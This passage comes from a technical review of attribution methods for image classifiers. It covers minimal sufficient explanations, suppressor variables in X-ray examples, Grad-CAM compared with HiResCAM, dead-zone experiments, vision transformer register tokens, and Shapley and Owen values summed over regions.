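Image classifiers behave like the OR model on some images. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a *minimal sufficient explanation* as a minimal set of image patches that keeps the network's confidence above a chosen fraction of its value for the full image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search for such sets in 5,000 ImageNet images, using a 7 by 7 grid of patches and a threshold of 90%. The search repeatedly extended the most promising of many combinations of patches. About 30% of the images had more than one explanation when two explanations could share at most one patch.

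This suggests that redundancy is common, though the figure is not exactly the share of images that follow the OR pattern. When two explanations share a patch, deleting one also damages the other. The search may also have missed some explanations, and the figure depends on the grid, the threshold and the baseline. Still, for many of these images, we should expect more than one correct answer to the question of which part of the picture produced the label. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) draws on this work to argue that a single heatmap is an incomplete explanation of a network's decision.

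Kelly and Chockler work with individual pixels instead of patches. Their sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's top label when all other pixels are set to zero. Their necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the label, and a *complete* explanation is a minimal set that does both. (This differs from the completeness of attributions.) Checking whether a set meets these definitions is computationally intractable in general, so their software ranks the pixels by estimated influence and adds them in that order until the set passes the tests.

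In one example from the paper, a ResNet-50 network labels a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small set of the photograph's pixels is enough to get the same label. Adding a few more of its pixels (10 according to the figure caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, even though the complete photograph is labeled "ladybug". This network is not *monotonic*, meaning that showing it more of an image can remove a label it had already given. A region that is sufficient against a blank background may therefore be insufficient when part of the real background is restored, so an insertion test supports a claim only about the context used in the test.

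Preserving the label is also much easier than preserving the score. In a photograph of a washbasin, a tiny set of pixels kept the label, but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. A larger, complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, and the network labelled the rest of the image "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence required 82% of the image, including pixels that lowered the score. On average, with Kelly and Chockler's own ranking, about 4% of an image was enough to keep the label, but a complete explanation with the original confidence required about 53%. A small region can therefore be enough for the label but fall far short of accounting for the score.

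Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, draw necessity and sufficiency as two separate heatmaps. For a class probability $p$, they measure the necessity of a group of image features by the relative fall when they remove the group, and its sufficiency by the share of $p$ that remains when they keep only the group:

$$E_N = \frac{p(\text{all}) - p(\text{without group})}{p(\text{all})}, \qquad E_S = \frac{p(\text{group only})}{p(\text{all})}.$$

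They then use Shapley values to divide each quantity among the individual features. For a photograph that a network correctly labelled "gull", they report that the lower wing was necessary and the head sufficient. For a photograph of a dog sled, the sled was necessary and the dog sufficient.

These findings would be odd if taken strictly. If the head is sufficient, deleting the wing leaves a sufficient region in place, so the wing should not be necessary. Kelly and Chockler prove that in a monotonic classifier every sufficient set overlaps every necessary one. The gull network may not be monotonic, or the wing and the head may be only *relatively* necessary and sufficient. SUNY rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so a map's brightest spot may be far from necessary or sufficient in absolute terms. The values of $E_N$ and $E_S$ for the wing and the head would help settle which explanation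 is right.

### Regions of an image and regions of input values

Recent papers also use the word "region" for something other than a place in the input. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, define an input region $A$ as a set of possible input values and an output region $B$ as a set of possible outputs. In a credit model, $A$ might contain all applicants with low income and several missed payments, and $B$ all predicted risks above 0.5. $A$ is sufficient for $B$ if placing the input in $A$ puts the output in $B$, and necessary if no input outside $A$ gives an output in $B$.

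Few interesting regions meet these conditions perfectly, so Chen, Liang and colleagues measure how nearly a pair does. They adapt the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, a standard quantity in causal inference. For a binary cause and a binary outcome, it is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Their version draws one input from inside $A$ and another, independently, from outside. For a deterministic model, it amounts to

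$$\mathrm{PNS}(A,B) = P\big(f(X) \in B \mid X \in A\big)\; P\big(f(X) \notin B \mid X \notin A\big).$$

If 90% of the inputs in $A$ lead to $B$ and 80% of those outside do not, the value is 0.72. SNRE searches for a pair $A$, $B$ with a high value. It bounds $A$ by a quadratic surface, such as an ellipsoid, and selects the features that matter for the boundary. In a demonstration with two concentric rings of points, $A$ shrank during training until it fitted the inner disc, which was the positive class.

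The formula draws complete new inputs from the data instead of changing one part of an input and holding the rest fixed. If X-rays with a bright corner tended to have a shadow on the lung, the set of X-rays with bright corners could score well even for a network that ignores corners. During training, SNRE reduces this risk by combining the selected features of one sample with the remaining features of another, which breaks up such correlations.

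On four datasets about credit risk, mushrooms and phishing websites, SNRE reached values from 0.750 to 0.988 and beat 17 other methods. The comparison favours SNRE because it optimises the quantity that the test measures, while several of the other methods return lists of features that the researchers had to convert into boxes. None of the experiments used images. Even an explanation with a perfect value would describe a general rule of the model ("inputs like these get outputs like those"), not which part of one X-ray produced its score.

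Amoukou and Brunel use "regional" in a similar sense. They group observations that share the same important variables and explain each one by the average importance of the variables in its group. By contrast, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines sufficient and complete explanations as minimal sets of pixels in one image, following the same line of work as Kelly and Chockler. Only definitions of this kind address a claim such as "the lower left lung drove the score".

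### Causing the score and causing the disease

A region can cause a model's score without causing, or even indicating, the condition that the model predicts. A shadow on a chest X-ray can be an effect of pneumonia, so painting over it may lower the predicted probability of pneumonia but does not change whether the patient has it. A model may also depend on a region that contains no information about the disease.

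Statisticians call an input a *suppressor variable* if it has no association with the target but improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with a linear example that follows a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on brain imaging. Adapted to an X-ray, let $z$ be the disease signal and let $\eta$ be the film's exposure relative to an average film, which varies independently of the disease. The brightness of the lung is $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the brightness of an empty corner is $x_2 = \eta$. The model

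$$f = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

recovers the signal perfectly, but only by using the corner. Suppose a hospital takes three films of the same patient, with $z = 1$ and different exposures. With a baseline of 0, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give these credits:

| Exposure | Lung brightness | Corner brightness | Score | Credit to lung | Credit to corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
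| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The patient and the score are the same in all three rows, but in the last row the corner appears to be the evidence for disease and the lung the evidence against it. That map is faithful, because setting the corner to 0 while holding the lung fixed lowers the score from 1 to −2, but it would still be a mistake to look for disease in the corner.

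The effect on the score also depends on where one intervenes. Editing the corner's pixels changes the score, but changing the film's exposure shifts the lung and the corner equally, so the score stays the same. Neither intervention affects the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make this point with an equivalent example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, and say that such cases "question the notion of a model 'using a feature'".

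Real suppressors cancel noise less perfectly, but they can still get a lot of credit. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $s_1$ in the informative input and $s_2$ in the suppressor, with correlation $c$ between the two. Wilming and colleagues show that the best linear classifier then gives the suppressor $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative input. With $c = 0.8$ and noise three times as large in the informative input, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the informative input's in absolute value, so keeping only the highest-ranked features would not remove the suppressor. Deletion-style tests do not expose the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could all act as suppressors in images. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor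 variables* (2021) found that many popular methods did poorly on synthetic data built to include suppressors.

Some methods do give suppressors zero. One, called Pattern, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between that input and the model's output. If $z$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, this gives the lung 1 and the corner 0. Pattern needs data as well as the model, because you can't tell from the weights alone whether an input contains signal or only noise to subtract.

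Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They consider this necessary for using attributions to check models, make discoveries or choose what to change in the world. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), as its title indicates, also treats crediting suppressors as an error. This condition suits claims about where an image shows signs of disease, but it is the wrong standard for claims about what drove the score. A map that gave the corner zero would wrongly imply that painting over the corner makes no difference to the score.

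A bright corner in the attribution map of an X-ray is ambiguous even when the map is faithful. The corner may hold a label that happens to be more common on films of sick patients, in which case the model has learned a shortcut that may fail at another hospital. Or the model may be using the corner to correct for exposure, which improves its predictions. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to check in the data whether the corner by itself predicts the diagnosis.

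## Why a highlighted place in a feature map may not be the source in the input

Before looking for an explanation in the data, the engineer should check that the bright corner of the heatmap corresponds to the corner of the X-ray. Class activation methods assign credit to the cells of a coarse grid, the *feature map*, and then enlarge that grid to the size of the image. The first step can credit a cell that the later layers ignore. Even when it credits the right cell, the enlarged map can be misleading, because the evidence in that cell may have come from pixels elsewhere in the image.

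### From CAM to Grad-CAM to HiResCAM

Let $A_j^k$ be the activation of channel $k$ in cell $j$ of a grid with $n$ cells. CAM, the original class activation map, requires a network that averages each channel over the grid and feeds the averages into one linear layer. With weights $w_k$ and bias $b$, the logit of the chosen class is

$$f = b + \sum_k w_k\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j A_j^k\Big) = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k w_k A_j^k.$$

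Changing the order of summation splits the logit into one term per cell, and CAM plots the values $c_j$.

Most software rescales these values before displaying them. It either sets negative cells to zero and divides by the largest value, or stretches the values to run from 0 to 1. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, point out that the displayed numbers no longer add up to the network's output. A cell can be shown as zero because its value is negative or the lowest in the image, even though the output depends on it. Since every map peaks at 1, a bright spot in one image may stand for a much smaller contribution than an equally bright spot in another.

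Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that do not average the grid, where the same channel can have different weights in different cells. Each channel's weight is its gradient averaged over the grid:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_j^k}, \qquad c_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_j^k\Big).$$

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this recipe, including the enlargement of the result to the size of the input.

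Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, objected to the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then sums over the channels:

$$c_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_j^k}\, A_j^k.$$

This is input times gradient, applied to the feature map instead of the pixels.

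A network with one channel and two cells shows what the averaging does. Let both activations be 1 and let the score be a weighted sum of them, so that the gradients are the weights. Before any clipping or rescaling, the two methods give:

| Gradients | Score (no bias) | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (3, −1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
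| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the score doesn't depend on the second cell, but Grad-CAM gives that cell half the credit. In the second row, the second cell lowers the score but still gets as much positive credit as the first. Grad-CAM has one weight per channel, so a channel's activation gets credit at the same rate in every cell.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer and HiResCAM uses the feature map from that convolutional layer. The logit is then linear in the activations, so setting all of a cell's activations to zero would lower the logit by exactly that cell's value. The values add up to the logit minus its bias.

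There is no such guarantee for networks with more layers after the grid, or for feature maps from earlier layers. Suppose a hidden layer makes the score saturate, as in $f = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - A_1 - A_2)$. When both activations are 1, the score is 1 and both gradients are zero, so HiResCAM produces a blank map, even though setting both activations to zero would lower the score to 0. Part of the guarantee still holds in any differentiable network, because if the score does not depend on a cell, the gradient for that cell is zero and HiResCAM assigns that cell zero.

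Many popular networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, average the grid before the final layer, so each channel's gradient is the same in every cell. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map, apart from clipping and scale. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) scored Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 5,000 ImageNet images and got identical results on five of six measures, with 2.2562 and 2.2563 on the last. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can distort the map in networks that keep the layout of the grid until the end, such as VGG and many face recognition models. Segmentation networks are also affected, which is why Seg-XRes-CAM departs from the averaging in the earlier Seg-Grad-CAM.

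Draelos and Carin measured this error on everyday photographs, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. For every object class, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the locations the model used. HiResCAM's error was zero, but this follows from the proof and is not independent evidence. Grad-CAM matched the outlines of the objects slightly better than HiResCAM, with an intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Someone who chose a method by how well it covers the object would therefore tend to choose Grad-CAM, even though it is less faithful to the model.

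The error can also make a sound model look bad. In two chest CT examples from Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor with only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the model, believing it used the wrong organ.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

It is usually hard to prove that a highlighted region played no part in a prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building a network that cannot use the bottom of its input. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG16, a standard image classifier, which left a final feature map of 14 by 14 cells. In the first dense layer, they permanently set all weights from the bottom nine rows of cells to zero. The lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or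 24% of its area, therefore cannot affect the output. The paper calls this strip the *dead zone*.

After training on ImageNet, the network still chose the correct class 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss was small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

They also proved a result for a simpler network before training. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a pooling layer and one linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell $j$, including those in the disconnected half, satisfies

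$$\mathbb{E}[c_j] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_j\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the grid before pooling, $h' \times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $m_j$ is the patch of the image that the filters read at cell $j$. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, so we should expect Grad-CAM to highlight any place where the image has some content.

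In a random network, the weighted sum in each cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average rises above zero only because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The theorem shows only that nothing in Grad-CAM keeps credit out of a disconnected region. Experiments are needed to find out how much credit ends up there after training.

For these, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images, one for each of 100 animal classes. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to 54 rows from the bottom of another. This leaves an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to fit. They then measured how much of each enlarged map $\Lambda$ lay in the dead zone:

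$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda\rVert_2}.$$

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The correct value is zero. These values are ratios of norms, not shares of total credit, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49%. Grad-CAM therefore scores well below a uniform map but far above zero, while EigenCAM is slightly worse than uniform. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are not much better than the gradient methods, even though they rerun the model with parts of the image or whole channels removed. They use those runs only to choose one weight per channel, then apply that weight to the whole grid, as Grad-CAM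 does.

HiResCAM gets a perfect score because the gradients in the masked cells are zero. The proof by Draelos and Carin does not explain the score, because VGG16 has three dense layers.

The percentages don't measure typical error rates, because the images put a second animal of the predicted class exactly where the network could not use it, which made the channels for that animal strongly active in the dead zone. Ordinary photographs would often produce less activity there, and ordinary networks have no dead zone. Zhang and Günther found a similar weakness in face recognition networks, which flatten the grid instead of averaging it. When they matched frontal photographs with profiles, the area under the deletion curve for accuracy was 74.9% for Grad-CAM and 59.3% for a version that skips the averaging. Lower is better, so the averaging had made the ranking of pixels worse.

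### From a grid cell to the pixels behind it

The mask covered nine of the 14 rows of cells, or 64% of the grid, but made only 24% of the image unusable. This is because a cell's *receptive field*, all the pixels that can influence it, is much larger than the square of image beneath it.

Its size follows from the layers below. Let $r$ be the width of a unit's receptive field in pixels and $s$ the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring units. A layer with filters of width $q$ and stride $t$ changes them to

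$$r \leftarrow r + (q-1)\,s, \qquad s \leftarrow s\,t.$$

In VGG16, every convolution has $q = 3$ and $t = 1$, and every pooling layer has $q = t = 2$. Starting from a single pixel, with $r = s = 1$, this gives:

| End of convolutional block | Spacing of cells | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 pixel | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 2 pixels | 14 pixels |
| 3 | 4 pixels | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 8 pixels | 92 pixels |
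| 5 | 16 pixels | 196 pixels |

A cell in the last grid lines up with a square 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, but a cell near the centre can respond to roughly three quarters of the image. The five rows of cells that Taimeskhanov and colleagues left connected line up with the top 80 rows of pixels. Their receptive fields reach down to row 170, so the dead zone is the 54 rows below that.

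HiResCAM therefore makes the opposite error on this network. It correctly gives zero to the nine masked rows of cells, but the enlarged map is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Pixel rows 89 to 170, more than a third of the image, can affect the score but never get credit. A reader who assumed the blank area was unused would be wrong about those rows, even though HiResCAM identified the right cells.

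In an extension of the two-cell example, three pixels in a row all equal 1, and the two cells sit above the first two. The convolutional filter gives each cell the value of the pixel one step to its right, so $A_1 = x_2$ and $A_2 = x_3$. The score is $f = A_1$. HiResCAM gives (1, 0), which is correct for the cells, but enlarging the map puts the credit on the first pixel. Deleting that pixel leaves the score at 1, while deleting the second lowers it to 0.

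It is less clear how often this happens in trained networks. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. A receptive field includes every pixel that can influence a cell, but those near its edge may have little effect in practice. Zhang and Günther, by contrast, argue that the assumption behind enlargement fails in deeper networks, and they developed FAME partly to test that assumption.

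FAME looks for small changes to the image that would silence one cell. Let $\mathcal{L} = \sum_k |A_j^k|$ be the total activation in cell $j$. Starting from $\bar{x} = x$, FAME repeats the step

$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_{\bar{x}}\mathcal{L}}{\max|\nabla_{\bar{x}}\mathcal{L}|}$$

This step is repeated 500 times, with $\eta$ equal to one brightness level out of 255. The absolute difference $|\bar{x} - x|$, converted to grey and blurred, is the map of pixels that influence the cell. The procedure comes from earlier work by Günther and others on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that alter a network's output.

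In a photograph of a bear, some cells in the last feature map of a ResNet-101 depended mainly on a small area, such as an ear or the head, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face recognition, the top row of cells in a shallow network depended on fairly fixed local areas, but in two deeper networks the top row depended largely on the middle of the face. If an enlarged map from one of these deeper networks highlights the forehead, the evidence could therefore come from around the nose.

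For this point, Zhang and Günther show pictures of a few examples but don't measure how far the influence typically spreads. FAME also finds pixels that could silence a cell if changed, and these may not be the pixels that activated it. For example, a new pattern in the background might suppress a cell that was responding to the bear.

Zhang and Günther also applied FAME directly to the class logit, which gives credit to pixels without going through a grid. They then removed pixels in order of credit and measured how quickly the networks' performance fell, where a higher score means a faster fall. FAME scored 0.43 against Grad-CAM's 0.27 when they removed the top 10% of pixels, and 1.15 against 1.04 at 30%. At 50%, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 2.26 against 2.17. Enlarged grids seem to miss some of the most important pixels, but part of FAME's advantage may come from its finer resolution.

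### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

In a convolutional network, receptive fields grow layer by layer. In a standard vision transformer, they cover the whole image from the first layer. The model cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each one by a vector called a *token*. In every layer, *attention* adds to each token a weighted average of information from all the tokens,

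$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1,$$

where the vector $v_j$ is computed from token $j$ and the weight $a_{ij}$ depends on how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. After one layer, the token for a patch of sky can already contain information about the aeroplane beside it. Many models also have a *class token*, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image for the final prediction.

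There are two common ways to draw a heatmap for such a model. One plots the class token's attention weights in the last layer. The other arranges the tokens from the last block in a grid and uses them as the feature map for Grad-CAM, which *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes as common practice. Both assign a token's credit to the patch where the token started.

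*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes tokens whose position in the feature map clearly does not match the source of their information in the input. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns image features without labels, about 2% of the tokens had roughly ten times the usual norm, or vector length. These tokens were mostly in background patches that looked much like their neighbours, and they appeared as bright specks in attention maps.

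Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what these outliers contained. The models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. But outliers were better for classifying the image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one outlier was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one given an ordinary token. On ImageNet, the gap was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the vision model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

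Where this information ends up is partly arbitrary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the high-norm outliers to a small set of neurons. Activating those neurons at other places in the image moved the outliers there. A bright speck in the attention map may therefore have little to do with the content of the patch beneath it.

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that correspond to no patch and that the model can use for storage. When they trained models with registers, the outliers disappeared and the attention maps became smooth. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

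But a smooth map may not be faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They recomputed the last attention layer's output for the class token using only the patch tokens or only the registers, and compared each result with the full output. In the two smaller models, the patch tokens reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the largest, the registers reproduced it better. For one image with a clean attention map, the output from the patches was essentially unrelated to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

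The patches still mattered to the large models, because the image information in the registers must have come from patches in earlier layers, but the last attention map does not show which patches. Lappe and Giese also found that in large models without dedicated registers, the class token itself can act as one, because it carries information forward from layer to layer.

These findings vary by model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original tests on four families of models. It confirmed the outliers in large models but also found them in small ones, including the small version of DeiT3 and the base version of OpenCLIP. The original DINO and the base version of DINOv2 had none. It also found that a bright speck in an attention map does not always correspond to a token with a high norm, so checking the norms is not enough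 to show that a map is reliable. All these families date from 2023 or earlier, and the percentages may differ for newer image models. However, the architecture allows information to mix in any transformer where every token can attend to every other.

Patches other than the outliers can also hold misplaced information. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the similarity between its final token and the class token. In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the highest-scoring patch was inside the box around the object in 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. With registers, the figure was 41.5%, so removing the outliers did not bring the highest scores back to the object.

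Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image and ran the transformer again. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Starting with the lowest-scoring patches reduced accuracy by up to 60% when they masked 70% of the image. The tokens that most resembled the final summary of the image thus sat mostly over background that the model did not need. This result fits better with Shi and colleagues' account of information spreading from the object into background tokens during processing than with their description of the model using background patches as a shortcut. If the model had relied on the background pixels themselves, masking them should have reduced accuracy.

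Shi and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a small transformer. The highest-scoring patch then fell on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. Most users will not give up that much accuracy for a better heatmap. They can instead test the patch directly by masking it in the image and rerunning the model. Replacing its token deep inside the network, as in activation patching, tests all the information the token holds by then, including information from the rest of the image.

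## From credit for pixels to credit for regions

An analyst can mask a whole lung as well as a single patch, but one who already has an attribution map will often add up the credit inside the lung instead. Whether that sum equals the change in score from masking the lung depends on how the model combines the lung with the rest of the image.

### When the sum equals the deletion effect

The simplest case is an additive model, in which each position contributes separately:

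$$f(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

If the score is a sum of terms $f_i(x_i)$, one per position, then replacing position $i$ with its baseline value lowers the score by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, whatever the other positions contain. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give position $i$ exactly this credit, so the credits inside any region add up to the drop in score when the whole region is replaced with its baseline values. Sum-of-Parts models are designed to be additive in this way over regions.

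Most networks also have interactions between positions. Let $I(T)$ be the part of the score that appears only when all the positions in the set $T$ are visible, so that

$$f(S) = f(\varnothing) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \neq \varnothing} I(T).$$

In the toy X-ray, $I(A) = 0.3$, $I(B) = 0.2$, $I(C) = 0.1$ and $I(\{A,B\}) = 0.2$. Deleting a region $R$ removes every term that involves at least one position in $R$. Shapley values divide each term equally among its members, a result that Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove in a more general form. The region therefore gets only the share $|T \cap R|/|T|$ of each term, and its summed Shapley values $\phi_i$ fall short of its deletion effect by

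$$\big[f(N) - f(N \setminus R)\big] - \sum_{i \in R} \phi_i = \sum_{T \cap R \neq \varnothing} \frac{|T \setminus R|}{|T|}\, I(T).$$

A term that lies entirely inside $R$ adds nothing to this gap, because $T \setminus R$ is empty. That is why the Shapley values of $A$ and $B$ summed to the correct deletion effect of 0.7, even though the two patches reinforce each other. The sum can be wrong only when interactions cross the region's boundary, and even then positive and negative terms may cancel.

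It is therefore enough for the model's score to be the sum of one function of the region and another of everything else, even if it isn't additive pixel by pixel. The region's Integrated Gradients attributions then also sum to the deletion effect. Its occlusion attributions do not, because occlusion counts interactions inside the region more than once, as it did for the lung.

### Three numbers for one region

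Suppose an image has three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which equal 1 when visible and 0 in the baseline, and the score is

$$f = 2a + 4bc + 6abc.$$

The full image scores 12 and the blank image scores 0. Let the region be $\{a, b\}$. Then two of the three terms cross its boundary.

Dividing each term equally gives every pixel a Shapley value of 4. For pixel $a$, this is the 2 it contributes alone plus a third of 6. The region's summed credit is 8.

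The analyst can instead treat the region as one player and pixel $c$ as the other. With only two players, the region's Shapley value is the average of its insertion and deletion effects. Showing only the region gives a score of 2, and deleting it lowers the score from 12 to 0, so the region gets $(2 + 12)/2 = 7$.

*Owen values*, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, combine the two approaches. They average over orders of arrival, as Shapley values do, but use only the orders that keep each region's pixels together. For the region $\{a, b\}$, these are $abc$, $bac$, $cab$ and $cba$. Pixel $a$ adds 2 in the first three and 8 in the last, an average of 3.5. Pixel $b$ also averages 3.5, and the two values sum to 7, the credit the region gets as one player. This equality always holds, so Owen values give a pixel map whose regional totals match the credit for whole regions.

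| Measure for the region $\{a, b\}$ | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of the pixels' occlusion credits | 18 |
| Sum of the pixels' Shapley values | 8 |
| Shapley value of the region as one player | 7 |
| Sum of the pixels' Owen values | 7 |
| Deletion effect | 12 |
| Insertion effect | 2 |

None of the summed credits equals the deletion effect. Treating the region as a single player removed the ambiguity about how to add up its pixels' credits, but the region's credit is still an average over cases with and without $c$.

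*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) interprets the most common version of the Shapley value as the change in the prediction from forcing a feature to its baseline value. This interpretation is exact only when features don't interact. In the example, pixel $a$ has a Shapley value of 4, but forcing it to 0 lowers the score by 8. The paper distinguishes that common version from one that conditions on a feature's observed value, notes that the two can differ greatly when features are correlated, and recommends that researchers state which one they computed.

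### The effect of where the boundaries fall

Grouping the same three pixels differently changes their Owen values:

| Division | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $\{a, b\}$ and $c$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| $a$ and $\{b, c\}$ | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| $\{a, c\}$ and $b$ | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Whichever pixel is in a region by itself gets the most credit, so an analyst could make any of the three look most important by choosing the regions, without changing the model, the image or the baseline.

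The discrepancy can be much larger in a bigger image. Suppose the score is 1 if all 100 pixels are visible and 0 otherwise, and a region contains 90 of them. The Shapley values of those 90 pixels sum to 0.90. If the analyst treats the region as one player and the other ten pixels as another, the region gets 0.50. If the ten pixels remain separate players, the region gets $1/11$, or about 0.09. The region's deletion effect is 1 in every case, because it does not depend on how the analyst divides the rest of the image.

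Zheng and colleagues argue that such conflicts are unavoidable and propose measuring whether a group of inputs acts as a unit in the model. Their ratio $Q$ takes the absolute interaction credit that a group's members receive and gives the fraction that comes from interactions containing the whole group. In the three-pixel example, $a$ and $b$ receive 8 in total, including 4 from the term $6abc$, so $Q = 0.5$. They also trained networks to reproduce formulas with known interactions. The average $Q$ was 0.948 for groups that always acted together and 0.013 for groups that never did. In a BERT-large language model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a $Q$ of 0.743, compared with 0.425 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half.

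A high $Q$ is a reason to treat a phrase or an image segment as one unit, but it does not measure how much that unit contributes. Zheng and colleagues' group attribution does not measure this either, because it counts only interactions that contain every member of the group. In the additive model $f = 2a + 2b$, no interaction contains both pixels, so the group $\{a, b\}$ gets zero even though deleting it removes the entire score.

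*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides each heartbeat in a heart recording into the waves that cardiologists already name and the flat background between them. It describes every region by a few features, such as its height and slope, and computes Owen values for the features. In 40 recordings of premature ventricular contractions, a type of early heartbeat, the QRS complex had the highest average credit, at 5.07 on the log-odds scale. This complex is the sharp spike produced as the ventricles contract, and doctors look there for this abnormality. The background came second with 3.42, but that figure is the sum of six stretches with averages between 0.21 and 0.89. The background therefore looks more important when the reader counts it as one region than as six.

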